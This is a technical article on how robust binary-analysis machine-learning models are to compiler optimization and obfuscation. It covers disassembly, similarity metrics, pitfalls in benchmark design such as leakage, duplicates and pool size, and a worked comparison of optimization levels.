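# Robustness of binary analysis models to compiler optimization, obfuscation and adversarial code

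## What binary analysis models do and what changes a binary

Binary analysis is the study of compiled programs without access to their source code. Security analysts use it to find known flaws in device firmware, sort malware into families and work out what undocumented programs do. The work is slow and requires expertise, and over the past decade researchers have trained machine-learning models to do parts of it. The task is difficult for these models because the same source code can produce different machine code. A function might compile to a dozen instructions or to four, and anyone who wants to disguise it can rewrite it further. A model is robust if its answers stay correct when a program's machine code changes but its behaviour does not.

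### From C source to a stripped binary

Take a C function that caps a value at a limit:

```c
int cap(int value, int limit) {
    if (value > limit)
        return limit;
    return value;
}
```

A compiler translates this text into an intermediate representation (a simplified form that does not depend on the processor), optimizes it, and then emits machine instructions. Each instruction is an elementary operation, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another address. With optimization switched off (level O0), the GCC compiler typically produces twelve instructions for a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor:

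```
      push rbp
      mov  rbp, rsp
      mov  [rbp-4], edi     ; store value
      mov  [rbp-8], esi     ; store limit
      mov  eax, [rbp-4]
      cmp  eax, [rbp-8]     ; compare the two
      jle  L2               ; value <= limit: jump to L2
      mov  eax, [rbp-8]     ; result is limit
      jmp  L3
L2:   mov  eax, [rbp-4]     ; result is value
L3:   pop  rbp
      ret
```

Names such as `eax` and `edi` stand for registers, the processor's own small storage cells, and square brackets stand for memory. At level O2 the same source shrinks to four instructions:

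```
      cmp    edi, esi
      mov    eax, esi       ; result is limit
      cmovle eax, edi       ; unless value <= limit
      ret
```

Analysts often draw a function as a control-flow graph. *BinBench* (Console, 2023), a benchmark for models of binary functions, defines it as a directed graph whose nodes are blocks of consecutive instructions and whose edges are the jumps between them. The O0 version of `cap` has four blocks in a diamond: a comparison, two branches and a common exit. The O2 version has one block and no edges, so comparing the shapes of the two graphs shows no similarity.

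Neither listing contains the words `cap`, `value` or `limit`. A compiled file can still carry a symbol table, which holds the names and addresses of functions, and debugging information, which maps machine code back to source lines and variables. Stripping removes both, and *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes it as standard practice. Analysis tools then build placeholder names from addresses, such as `sub_FFB80`. The only traces of the type `int` are the width of the registers and the choice of a signed comparison. Optimization makes even these traces less clear, because one register may hold a pointer at the start of a function and an integer at the end, as *From Heuristics to Transformers* (2026), a survey of type inference, points out. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) presents ByteTR, a type-recovery system that reaches an average precision of 75.84% on stripped programs.

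Larger functions lose more. *Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) follows `xmlFreeEntity`, a LibXML2 library function that releases a piece of an XML document from memory. In the stripped build, it is one of about 2,300 functions. The source expression `entity->doc` has become a read from memory at `param_1 + 0x40`. The compiler has also split the function into two halves, one for entities with a document and one for entities without, so one test now appears in both halves.

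### Disassembly

Before a model can use any of this, a tool must disassemble the file, turning its bytes back into instructions. No method can do this correctly for every program, because code and data look alike. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a program jumps over a single data byte, `2A`, and lands on `C3`, the return instruction. A disassembler that reads the bytes in order combines the two into `sub al, bl`, a subtraction that isn't in the program, and misses the return.

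Reading straight on in this way is called linear sweep. Recursive descent instead starts from a known address and follows the jumps, which avoids most data but leaves gaps wherever the program computes a jump's destination while it runs. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined nine open-source tools in *SoK* and found that recursive descent alone missed 49.35% of the code on average. Practical tools fill the gaps with heuristics, such as searching for byte patterns that usually start a function.

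Finding function boundaries in a stripped file takes the same kind of guesswork. Springer, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Padding Matters* that the commercial disassembler IDA found function starts in a 64-bit Windows build of the Chromium browser with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 98.44%. The result depends on compiler conventions, though. When the team randomized the filler bytes that sit between functions and never run, the scores of learning-based detectors fell by 30 to 70 percentage points.

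The choice of disassembler affects the later stages of analysis. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) reports 3,542 errors for IDA and none for Ghidra on one benchmark program, but none for IDA and 3,333 for Ghidra on another. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a language model searching for bugs found an average of 85 unique bugs per run with IDA Pro's output, 87 with Binary Ninja's and 70 with Ghidra's. A robustness score therefore applies to the whole chain of tools, and changing the disassembler changes the system being tested.

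### Three jobs

**Function similarity.** The model receives two compiled functions and returns a score for how similar they are. Analysts can use these scores to match an unknown function against a database of labelled ones. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, count two functions as similar if they come from the same source code, whatever the compiler, its settings or the processor. However, different source code can compile to identical instructions. Godbolt (2025), in *You can't fool the optimiser*, wrote several C functions that add two numbers in different ways, including one with a loop and one that calls itself, and the compiler reduced each to the same single ARM instruction. The source-code definition counts these functions as dissimilar, although no model could tell them apart.

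**Decompilation** turns machine code back into something like C. Rule-based decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra disassemble the code, lift it to an intermediate representation, rebuild the control-flow graph, infer types and then restore loops and conditions. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) dates the neural alternative to 2018, when researchers first treated decompilation as translation from one language to another. Neural decompilers can produce fluent code that is wrong.

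**Detection of malware or known vulnerabilities.** A malware detector labels a whole program as harmful or harmless, or assigns it to a family. A vulnerability search usually relies on function similarity. The analyst takes a function with a published flaw and looks for copies of it in other products. A match doesn't establish that the copy is still vulnerable, because the repaired version of a function closely resembles the flawed one. In `xmlFreeEntity`, for example, the repair removes five of six ownership tests and leaves most of the remaining code unchanged. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, inspected 500 correct matches from device firmware and found that only 56% were still vulnerable.

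### Inputs, architectures and embeddings

Binary analysis models differ in what they take as input. Raw bytes need no disassembly but change with almost every compiler setting. Instruction sequences are more informative, and many systems normalize them by replacing addresses and constants with placeholders. Graphs add control flow or data flow. Lifted or decompiled code removes many differences between processors but requires another tool that can fail. Execution traces record what code does when it runs, either directly or in an emulator.

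The architectures mostly come from work on text and on graphs:

- Fuzzy hashing, as in Catalog1, involves no learning and computes a short signature that stays similar when the bytes are similar.
- Word-embedding models such as Asm2Vec treat instructions as words and learn a vector for each function from the instructions that occur together in it.
- SAFE feeds a sequence of instruction vectors to a recurrent network with attention, which weights the instructions before combining them.
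- Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, relate every token of a function to every other; jTrans and Trex are examples, and Trex also learns from short execution traces during training.
- Graph neural networks such as Gemini pass information along the edges of a control-flow graph and combine the results into one vector, while HermesSim does so on a graph of data and control dependencies drawn from lifted code.
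- Graph matching networks process two graphs together and score the pair directly.

Some of these designs truncate long functions, so code beyond the cutoff cannot affect the score. SAFE accepts at most 512 instructions and the transformer BinShot at most 256 tokens, according to *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Most of these models represent a function by an embedding, a list of numbers, and compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them. For two-dimensional embeddings *u* and *v* the formula is

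cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where |*u*| is the length √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²). Suppose a model maps the O0 version of `cap` to (3, 4), the O2 version to (4, 3) and an unrelated function to (4, −3). All three have length 5. The two versions of `cap` score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the O0 version scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0 against the stranger. Training adjusts the model until pairs from the same source score high and other pairs score low. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

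Embeddings are popular because they reduce the computation needed for large searches. The analyst computes an embedding once for every function in the pool (the set of candidates) and afterwards compares only lists of numbers. A graph matching network has to process each new query together with every candidate. In Marcelli and colleagues' re-implementation, it was the most accurate of the models that compare pairs directly, but they judged it less scalable.

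### Three sources of change

Compilers change code to make it faster or smaller. Obfuscators change it to make it harder for people and tools to understand, and both software vendors protecting their products and malware authors use them. An adversary, as the term is used here, changes a program to make a particular model err. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of function similarity, sorts differences by level rather than purpose. Compiler and processor settings are at the lowest level, obfuscation is in the middle, and separate programs that different people wrote for the same task are at the highest.

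For a tester, it is more useful to classify changes by intent, since the same change can serve different purposes. To set a register to zero, a program can use `mov rax, 0` or `xor rax, rax`. A compiler uses the second because it takes three bytes instead of seven. An obfuscator may swap one for the other to break a signature, and an adversary may make the swap only where it lowers a model's score. (The swap is safe only if no later instruction relies on the processor's status flags, which `xor` alters.) Compiler settings vary without regard to the model, so an average over many builds fairly summarizes their effect on it. An adversary looks for the worst case, which can be bad even when the average is good.

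Uhm and colleagues distinguish false negatives, in which the model scores two versions of one function as different, from false positives, in which it scores unrelated functions as similar. They consider false negatives easier to provoke because the changed code only has to appear different from the original, whereas a false positive requires it to appear similar to a chosen target.

### Missed matches and how to measure them

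In a vulnerability search, an analyst can inspect a false positive and discard it, but has no way to see a missed match in the results. The search returns its best candidates whether or not the flawed function is among them, so a list that misses the function looks the same as one for a product that never contained it. Yang and colleagues note that the function may also be lost before the search, when the tool fails to recover it from the file, which leaves the query with no counterpart.

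Shi and colleagues measured how much such a search can miss. They searched for 54 vulnerable functions among 3.7 million functions from 58 firmware images. Over 300 hours of expert review established that the pool held 1,442 true counterparts, a count that an analyst in the field would not have. HermesSim, one of the two strongest models, had a recall (the share of true counterparts found) of 45.4% in the first ten results and 78.5% in the first fifty. Recall at ten was low partly because the median query had 23 counterparts, more than ten results can hold.

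Each model needs its own similarity threshold. The best threshold was 0.49 for HermesSim and 0.98 for a graph matching network, so a score of 0.9 can be interpreted only after calibrating the model that produced it.

Three metrics recur in tests where each query has one correct match. Suppose the pool holds five functions and the model scores them against a query as follows:

| Rank | Candidate | Score | Same source as the query? |
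|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.93 | no |
| 2 | B | 0.88 | yes |
| 3 | C | 0.61 | no |
| 4 | D | 0.40 | no |
| 5 | E | 0.12 | no |

Recall@1 is the share of queries whose correct match ranks first, so this query contributes 0. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the rank of the correct match, and this query contributes 1/2. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false pair. Here it is 3/4, because B scores higher than three of the four wrong candidates.

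In a second query, the correct match scores 0.70 and ranks first, ahead of wrong candidates at 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Across both queries, Recall@1 is 1/2 and MRR is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. AUC pools the pairs from both queries. Comparing each of the two true pairs with each of the eight false ones gives sixteen comparisons, and the true pair scores higher in fourteen, so the AUC is 0.875.

AUC is thus the easiest of the three to score well on, and it can rank models differently. In the hardest setting that Marcelli and colleagues tested, a version of SAFE had a higher AUC than a graph network with Gemini's features (0.83 against 0.81) but a much lower Recall@1 (0.09 against 0.28). An AUC of 0.83 means that, on average, about 17 in every 100 false pairs score higher than a true one. That may be tolerable for a yes-or-no decision on a single pair, but in a search it places many wrong candidates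 above the right one, and the number grows with the size of the pool.

MRR can also be misleading. Marcelli and colleagues searched the firmware of a Netgear router for four vulnerable functions from the OpenSSL library, using queries compiled for a different processor. The network with Gemini's features ranked them 432, 3, 1 and 155. Ranks beyond ten count as zero in the variant of MRR they used, so the score is (0 + 1/3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.33. That was among the better embedding results in the comparison, but an analyst who read only the first ten candidates for each query would have missed two of the four vulnerabilities.

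## Designing a test that does not inflate the scores

A similarity model's score depends on the test as well as the model. In 2022, Marcelli and colleagues re-implemented ten published approaches and compared them on the same data, seven open-source projects compiled with eight compiler versions at five optimization levels for three processor families. Many recent models had similar accuracy, although the developers of each had claimed an improvement. The original studies had used different programs, rules for choosing pairs, and metrics, so readers could not compare their results.

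A test designer has to decide which change to apply to the code, how to separate training programs from test programs, how to treat duplicates, what counts as a true match, how many candidates to search and which metric to report. Each of these decisions can raise the score without improving the model.

### Which change to test

Some changes in compilation hardly alter the machine code. Catalog1, a fuzzy hash of raw bytes, is a useful gauge of this because it involves no learning. When Marcelli and colleagues varied one setting at a time, its AUC was 0.99 between versions of one compiler, 0.92 between optimization levels and 0.85 between compilers. When they varied all three together, it dropped to 0.73. A claim that a model is robust "to compilers" can therefore rest on a test that a byte hash would pass. Readers can check for this by looking up the exact settings used to compile each half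 of a pair.

A test can also inflate scores if the wrong candidates were compiled with different settings from the true match. If the query and its true match are Intel code and the wrong candidates are ARM code, a model can reject the wrong candidates by their processor alone. In *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) prevented this in BinKit, a benchmark of 243,128 binaries from 51 GNU software packages. For each query, they picked one true and one false match with the same compiler settings, so a model could not use the settings to tell the two apart.

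Fan and colleagues designed EXHIB to cover more kinds of change than earlier benchmarks. Its five datasets span the three levels of their taxonomy:

| Dataset | Level | Programs | What differs within a pair | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | low | 181 open-source libraries | processor, 32 or 64 bits, compiler, version, optimization level | 1,601,164 |
| Firmware | low | chip vendors' example code | version of the ARM compiler, optimization level | 19,794 |
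| Malware | low | published source code of Linux malware | compiler, version, optimization level | 6,225 |
| Obfuscated | mid | programs from the standard set | obfuscation only | 139,045 |
| Semantic | high | C solutions to programming-contest problems | who wrote the source code | 4,165 |

They ran nine models on these sets, including six introduced in section 1. Of the other three, FunctionSimSearch is a fuzzy hash of instructions and fragments of the control-flow graph. Zeek applies a small neural network to chains of dependent instructions in lifted code. The last, by Massarelli and colleagues (not Marcelli's team), is a graph network that uses learned instruction embeddings. Each cell below gives the AUC, followed by Recall@1 where the team reported it.

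| Model | Standard, all settings mixed | Firmware, optimization level | Malware, compiler settings | Obfuscated | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog1 | 0.66 / 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.27 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.72 / 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.68 / 0.18 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.16 | 0.53 / 0.17 |
| SAFE | 0.86 / 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.30 |
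| Trex | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.82 / 0.34 |
| Massarelli's network | 0.88 / 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.14 |
| Gemini | 0.90 / 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.83 / 0.33 |
| Zeek | 0.91 / 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.17 |
| HermesSim | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.21 |

HermesSim leads or ties in the first four columns but falls to the level of a byte hash in the last. Most models scored lower on firmware than on ordinary software, even when the same variable was changed. Across optimization levels, Trex scored 0.95 on the standard set and 0.75 on firmware, and Zeek scored 0.89 and 0.69. The malware scores are high, but Fan and colleagues compiled that set themselves from source code, so the scores are little evidence of how the models would do on malware in circulation, which may be compressed or encrypted.

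Even within one column, the score depends on which kinds of pairs the test set contains. HermesSim's Recall@1 on the standard set was 0.99 when only the processor and its word size changed, 0.72 when only the compiler settings changed, and 0.91 when everything varied at random. The random mixture probably scored higher than the compiler-only test because it contains many easy pairs. The obfuscated set is also a mixture. Asm2Vec had an AUC of 1.00 on code from Tigress, which obfuscates source code, and 0.68 on code from obfuscators built into the LLVM compiler.

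For the semantic set, Fan and colleagues examined the true pair that HermesSim scored lowest. Both programs decide whether a train from station X to station Y stops at station Z. One uses a loop to move the train station by station, and the other checks two inequalities. HermesSim's graph of data and control dependencies removes much of what a compiler changes but keeps the programmer's method, which differs between these two programs. The team credits Trex's better result to the execution traces in its training. The experiment does not rule out another possible explanation, which is that HermesSim had only 2,322 functions of this kind to learn from, whereas Trex came pretrained. Not every user needs a model that can match programs with different methods. Someone searching for copies of a flawed function has little use for an independent program that does the same job without the flaw.

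### Separating training from test data

Functions from one project share data structures, macros and coding style. If a project's functions appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognizing the project. Saul, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* that many earlier studies had put functions from the same binary in both sets. Their benchmark, REFuSe-Bench, keeps all builds of the same source code in the same set.

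BinKit splits its data less strictly. Kim and colleagues kept all versions of one source function together but allowed different functions from the same package to appear in both the training and test sets. This posed little risk for their own model, which only chooses among 47 simple counts, such as the number of blocks or calls, but a neural network with millions of parameters can memorize far more. EXHIB splits by project, except for its semantic set, which it splits by submission, so solutions to one contest problem can appear in both training and testing.

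Leakage can come from a pretrained model's original training data. Saul and colleagues tested the transformer jTrans on seven well-known Windows libraries and noted that Linux builds of four of them had been in its training data.

A test can also inflate scores by using the same transformations as the training set. Fan and colleagues trained most of their models from scratch on each dataset's own training split. (Trex came pretrained, and the fuzzy hashes need no training.) HermesSim therefore earned its perfect score on the obfuscated test set with new programs but obfuscators it had been trained on. To measure how a model handles an unfamiliar obfuscator, a tester must keep that tool out of the training set.

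### Removing duplicates

Splitting by project can leave the same code on both sides of the split, because projects copy from each other. Saul and colleagues found code from Stack Overflow and open-source repositories pasted into many projects, and one runtime function, `__raise_securityfailure`, in more than 783,000 of their binaries. They confined any function that occurred in more than half of the binaries to one side, then deleted functions with identical bytes within each side. Less common copies, and copies that a compiler has changed slightly, can still end up on both sides. The team suggests trying a lower threshold.

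Duplicates inside the test set also distort the scores. Two optimization levels can produce the same instructions for a simple function, and matching that pair doesn't test whether a model is robust to optimization. For this reason, Fan et al. and Marcelli et al. filtered functions by a hash of their content. Functions that appear in many programs are also counted repeatedly unless the copies are removed. The 105 programs in GNU coreutils share about 80% of their functions, and when Kim et al. removed duplicates within each package, they lost 54% of the functions left after their earlier filters.

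Suppose 30% of the queries have a copy in the training data, and a model finds 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its overall score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565, which is 0.165 higher than its score of 0.40 on code it has never seen.

### Labelling the true matches

Section 1 defined similar functions as those compiled from the same source code, but a dataset needs a mechanical rule for deciding this. Saul and colleagues scored one model on their Windows test set under four such rules:

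| Two functions match if they share | MRR |
|---|---|
| project, name and parameter types | 0.088 |
| project and name | 0.130 |
| name and parameter types | 0.615 |
| name | 0.731 |

For a fixed set of queries, a looser matching rule can raise a search score but never lower it, because each extra acceptable answer gives the model another chance to rank one first. Under the loosest rule, the `main` functions of two unrelated programs count as a match. The strictest rule is too strict, since most of the model's apparent mistakes under it were functions with the same name and purpose from different projects. The team used the third rule for its main results because the models it compared against used similar labels.

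BinKit counts two functions as a match only if they have the same function name, source file, line number, package and program name. This rule is precise, but it treats a library function copied into another package as a wrong answer. EXHIB requires the same source project and function name. Scores from the two benchmarks would not be comparable even for the same model, and readers cannot correct for the difference if a paper does not state its rule.

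### Functions that never enter the test

Some datasets leave out cases that models often get wrong. When a compiler inlines a function, it replaces a call to that function with a copy of its body, so the caller contains code from two source functions. Marcelli and colleagues switched inlining off because it would have made their labels ambiguous. This is reasonable for comparing models, but ordinary optimized software contains inlined code, so the scores exclude one of the main reasons that models fail on it. In the large study by Shi and colleagues, functions affected by inlining made up 51.5% of the queries but 81.8% of HermesSim's failures. BinKit provides separate sets of builds with and without inlining, so a tester can measure the difference.

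Some evaluations also leave out small functions. Marcelli and colleagues followed earlier practice and dropped every function with fewer than five blocks, which removed 18.2 million of their 26.8 million functions. Fan and colleagues applied the same cutoff. It would exclude both versions of `cap` from section 1, which has four blocks at O0 and one at O2. Small functions contain so few instructions that many unrelated ones look alike, and the pool an analyst searches in practice contains many of them. The cutoff also favours functions that remain large after optimization.

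Larger functions can be harder. On functions that passed the filter, the best embedding model in Marcelli's comparison had an AUC of 0.89 for those with fewer than 20 blocks and 0.76 for those with more than 100. The results don't cover functions below the cutoff, which made up about two thirds of the total.

### How many candidates to search

The size of the pool can change a search score more than the choice of model. Suppose each wrong candidate has a probability *p* of scoring higher than the true match, independently of the others. In a pool of *N* functions with one true match, the model ranks that match first only if all *N* − 1 wrong candidates score lower:

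Recall@1 = (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1).

With *p* = 0.001, Recall@1 is 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.91 in a pool of 100 and 0.999⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00005 in a pool of 10,000. The AUC is 0.999 in both cases. Measured scores also fall as the pool grows, but much more slowly. The last column shows the scores Saul and colleagues obtained with jTrans on BinaryCorp, the Linux dataset that jTrans's developers had released.

| Pool size | Formula with *p* = 0.001 | jTrans on BinaryCorp |
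|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.63 |

The formula fails because it assumes that a wrong candidate is equally likely to outrank the correct match for every query. A long function with unusual constants resembles few others, while a short wrapper resembles thousands. Suppose *p* is 0.000001 for 90% of queries and 0.01 for the other 10%. The average is still about 0.001, but Recall@1 is now about 0.94 in a pool of 100 and 0.89 in a pool of 10,000, because most of the hard queries already fail in the small pool and nearly all the easy ones still succeed in the large one.

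Wrong candidates come in families, such as the many near-identical accessor functions of one library, so they aren't independent of each other. If one member of a family outranks the correct match, the rest tend to as well. Larger pools may also bring in programs of a different kind, which can be easier or harder to reject. The score for a large pool therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from one result on a small pool.

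Shi and colleagues measured how the MRR of five models changed with pool size, using pools that contained code for different processors. MRR dropped steeply until the pool reached about 20,000 functions, then more gradually, without levelling off completely. Most studies stop at 10,000 functions, where MRR is still dropping steeply.

Marcelli and colleagues compared models using only 100 wrong candidates for each true match. Their best embedding model, a graph neural network, reached an MRR of 0.52 in the most varied setting. When Saul and colleagues ran the released model against that dataset's entire test set of 668,400 functions, its MRR was between 0.05 and 0.08. They could give only a range because they retrieved just the 30 nearest candidates for each query. Almost any real program has more than 100 functions. Even cJSON, the smallest library in their collection, has 217.

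A capped pool also reveals part of the answer, because the tester must know the true match to include it. An analyst examining an unknown program has no guarantee that the pool contains a match.

The usual excuse for small pools is computing time, which is a real obstacle for some methods. HermesSim needed 2.79 seconds per 100 functions on EXHIB's standard set. At that rate, it would take about 29 hours to process the 3.7 million firmware functions from section 1, though it would only need to do so once.

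### A cheap baseline

Without a simple method for comparison, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects a good model or an easy test. Saul and colleagues built one called REFuSe, a small convolutional network that slides learned filters along a function's raw bytes. It needs the function's boundaries but no disassembled instructions or graphs. Its MRR was 0.61 on their Windows test set, against 0.26 for both jTrans and the graph network from Marcelli's comparison. It also came first on the Windows libraries, on Marcelli's Linux data and on a collection of real malware. On BinaryCorp, jTrans scored 0.69 and REFuSe 0.47, but jTrans searched only 10,000 functions, compared with 4.79 million for REFuSe.

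Extra training data explains part of REFuSe's lead. It was trained on about 83 million Windows functions, while earlier models had mostly been trained on small Linux collections. The team therefore retrained the graph network on the same data, which barely helped (it scored 0.27), and fine-tuned jTrans on a sample of 25 million functions, which raised its score to 0.48.

Some features of the tests also favoured raw bytes. The builds of the Windows libraries differed in library version but not in compiler or optimization level. The malware test counted any two functions from the same malware family as a match. On Marcelli's data, a query could match any of a function's many builds, including one from a neighbouring version of the same compiler, which even a hash with no machine learning can find. REFuSe's results therefore do not establish that byte-based matching works on heavily optimized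 code, but they do show that the more elaborate models did not perform well enough on these tests to justify their complexity. Any new model should have to beat a simple baseline like REFuSe on the same data.

### Which metric to report

As section 1 explained, a model with a high AUC can still search poorly. Across compiler settings on EXHIB's standard set, the contrast with Recall@1 is plain:

| Model | AUC | Recall@1 |
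|---|---|---|
| Catalog1 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| SAFE | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| HermesSim | 0.97 | 0.72 |

SAFE's AUC is slightly higher than the byte hash's and not very far below HermesSim's. But in a search, SAFE ranks the right function first (Recall@1) about half as often as the byte hash and less than one sixth as often as HermesSim. Fan and colleagues do not state how many candidates each query had, so readers can use the Recall@1 figures to rank the nine models but not to predict what an analyst with a larger pool would find.

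Researchers have sound reasons to report AUC. Kim and colleagues chose it because the number of comparisons needed to rank every function against every other grows with the square of the dataset's size. AUC also suits decisions about whether a single pair of functions matches. Console's BinBench benchmark uses it for that task and uses retrieval metrics for searching a database. BinBench also withholds the labels of its final test set, so researchers can't tune their models to the answers.

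A model can have a good MRR and still rank some matches badly, as the router search in section 1 showed. Saul and colleagues' interpretation of an MRR of 0.6, that a user examines 1.67 results on average before finding a match, holds only if the match has about the same rank in every query. A model that ranks the match first for 60 queries in 100 and very low for the other 40 also scores 0.6, but its user would never find those 40 matches. Reporting recall at the number of results an analyst will inspect, together with the pool size, avoids this ambiguity.

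### Checklist for reading a robustness claim

1. **Change.** Find the compiler, version, optimization level and processor on both sides of a pair. If several vary at random, look for separate results on the hardest combination.
2. **Split.** Look for a split by project. "We randomly divided the functions" is a warning sign. For a pretrained model, compare the list of training programs with the test programs.
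3. **Familiarity.** Check whether the training data contained the same compilers and obfuscators as the test. If it did, the score does not cover new ones.
4. **Duplicates.** Look for two separate steps, one against copies shared between training and test data and one against pairs with identical code.
5. **Labels.** Find the rule for a true match, and try it on two unrelated `main` functions and on one library function that two projects share.
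6. **Exclusions.** Check whether the authors disabled inlining or set a minimum function size, and what share of the functions they removed.
7. **Pool.** Find the number of candidates and the number of true matches among them. Treat a Recall@1 without a pool size as a ranking of models only.
8. **Metric.** If the paper proposes a search tool but reports only AUC, assume that its search performance is unknown.
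9. **Baseline.** Look for a byte hash or a small byte-level network on the same test. If the baseline scores nearly as well, the test was easy or the model adds little.

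## Testing across optimization levels and compiler flags

Varying the optimization level is the standard robustness test for a similarity model. In *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference*, Ren, Ho and colleagues (2021) surveyed 47 papers on comparing binaries and found that all of them used the compilers' default levels. Twenty-two claimed resistance to optimization and treated comparing O0 code with O3 code as the worst case. That pair is much harder to match than most others, but flags outside the default levels can produce code that is even harder to match.

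### One loop at O0 and O3

This C function adds up eight integers:

```c
int sum8(const int *a) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

At O0, GCC typically produces 19 instructions in four blocks:

```
      push rbp
      mov  rbp, rsp
      mov  [rbp-24], rdi       ; store a
      mov  dword [rbp-4], 0    ; s = 0
      mov  dword [rbp-8], 0    ; i = 0
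      jmp  L2
L3:   mov  eax, [rbp-8]
      cdqe
      lea  rdx, [rax*4]
      mov  rax, [rbp-24]
      add  rax, rdx
      mov  eax, [rax]          ; load a[i]
      add  [rbp-4], eax        ; s += a[i]
      add  dword [rbp-8], 1    ; i++
L2:   cmp  dword [rbp-8], 7
      jle  L3
      mov  eax, [rbp-4]
      pop  rbp
      ret
```

At O3 it produces 11 instructions in one block:

```
      movdqu xmm0, [rdi]       ; a[0] to a[3]
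      movdqu xmm1, [rdi+16]    ; a[4] to a[7]
      paddd  xmm0, xmm1        ; four additions at once
      movdqa xmm1, xmm0
      psrldq xmm1, 8
      paddd  xmm0, xmm1        ; four partial sums become two
      movdqa xmm1, xmm0
      psrldq xmm1, 4
      paddd  xmm0, xmm1        ; two become one
      movd   eax, xmm0
      ret
```

Four compiler passes, or rewriting steps, explain most of the difference. Register allocation keeps `s` in a register, whereas the O0 code reads and writes it in memory on every iteration. Vectorization uses 128-bit registers that hold four integers each, so the loop needs two iterations instead of eight. Unrolling writes those two iterations out one after the other. Dead-code removal then deletes the counter `i`, the comparison with 7 and both jumps, which are no longer needed. The processor executes 91 instructions in the first version and 11 in the second,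 and only `ret` appears in both listings.

Ren and colleagues describe other passes with similar effects. A compiler may replace division by 255 with a multiplication, which is faster. It may turn a `switch` statement into a lookup table or a binary search, which adds branches. Tail-call optimization replaces a call at the end of a function with a jump, so a disassembler can misidentify where the function ends. GCC applies it to about 10% of the functions in Coreutils at O3. Inlining, which the next section covers, changes functions more than any of these.

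### Which pairs to test

The five common levels (O0, O1, O2, O3 and Os) give ten pairs of different levels, and some pairs are much harder than others. Every level above O0 keeps variables in registers, so nearly every instruction that touches a variable differs between O0 and any other level. Going from O2 to O3 adds far fewer passes, several of which only affect loops. The `cap` function from section 1 compiles to the same four instructions at both levels. Fan and colleagues warn that easy pairs like this can inflate scores.

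The transformer jTrans is a useful reference point because its developers published a score for each of six pairs. Its input is a function's instructions as a sequence of at most 512 tokens. To preserve control flow, jTrans represents the target of each jump with the same vector that marks the target's position in the sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens and to predict where jumps lead. Fine-tuning then pulls together the embeddings of functions from the same source. *jTrans* (2022) reports these Recall@1 scores on BinaryCorp-26M, a set of about 26 million functions from Arch Linux packages, with whole projects kept on one side of the training split:

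| Pair | jTrans, pool of 32 | jTrans, pool of 10,000 | SAFE, pool of 10,000 | Asm2Vec, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 and O3 | 0.941 | 0.499 | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| O0 and Os | 0.949 | 0.550 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| O1 and Os | 0.964 | 0.648 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| O2 and Os | 0.964 | 0.648 | 0.343 | 0.413 |
| O1 and O3 | 0.970 | 0.668 | 0.314 | 0.376 |
| O2 and O3 | 0.981 | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
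| Average | 0.962 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.320 |

Asm2Vec finds 64% of matches between O2 and O3 but only 10% between O0 and O3, so its average of 32% represents neither case well. Testing with a small pool of candidates also makes the drop in accuracy on harder pairs of optimization levels look smaller. With 32 candidates, jTrans scores only 4 percentage points lower on its hardest pair than on its easiest, but with 10,000 the gap is 24 points. A test therefore needs a large pool and a separate score for each pair.

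The most relevant pair of optimization levels to test depends on the intended use. Software vendors rarely ship code built at O0 or O1, so Shi and colleagues ran one of their tests with and without those two levels. The test also varied the processor and compiler, and inlining was off. Leaving out O0 and O1 raised the Recall@1 of a graph matching network from 0.450 to 0.597, but raised HermesSim's only from 0.885 to 0.893. An analyst who has the source of a vulnerable function can compile the query at O2 and avoid much of the difficulty that O0 causes, so testing O2 against Os is more relevant to that analyst than testing O0 against O3.

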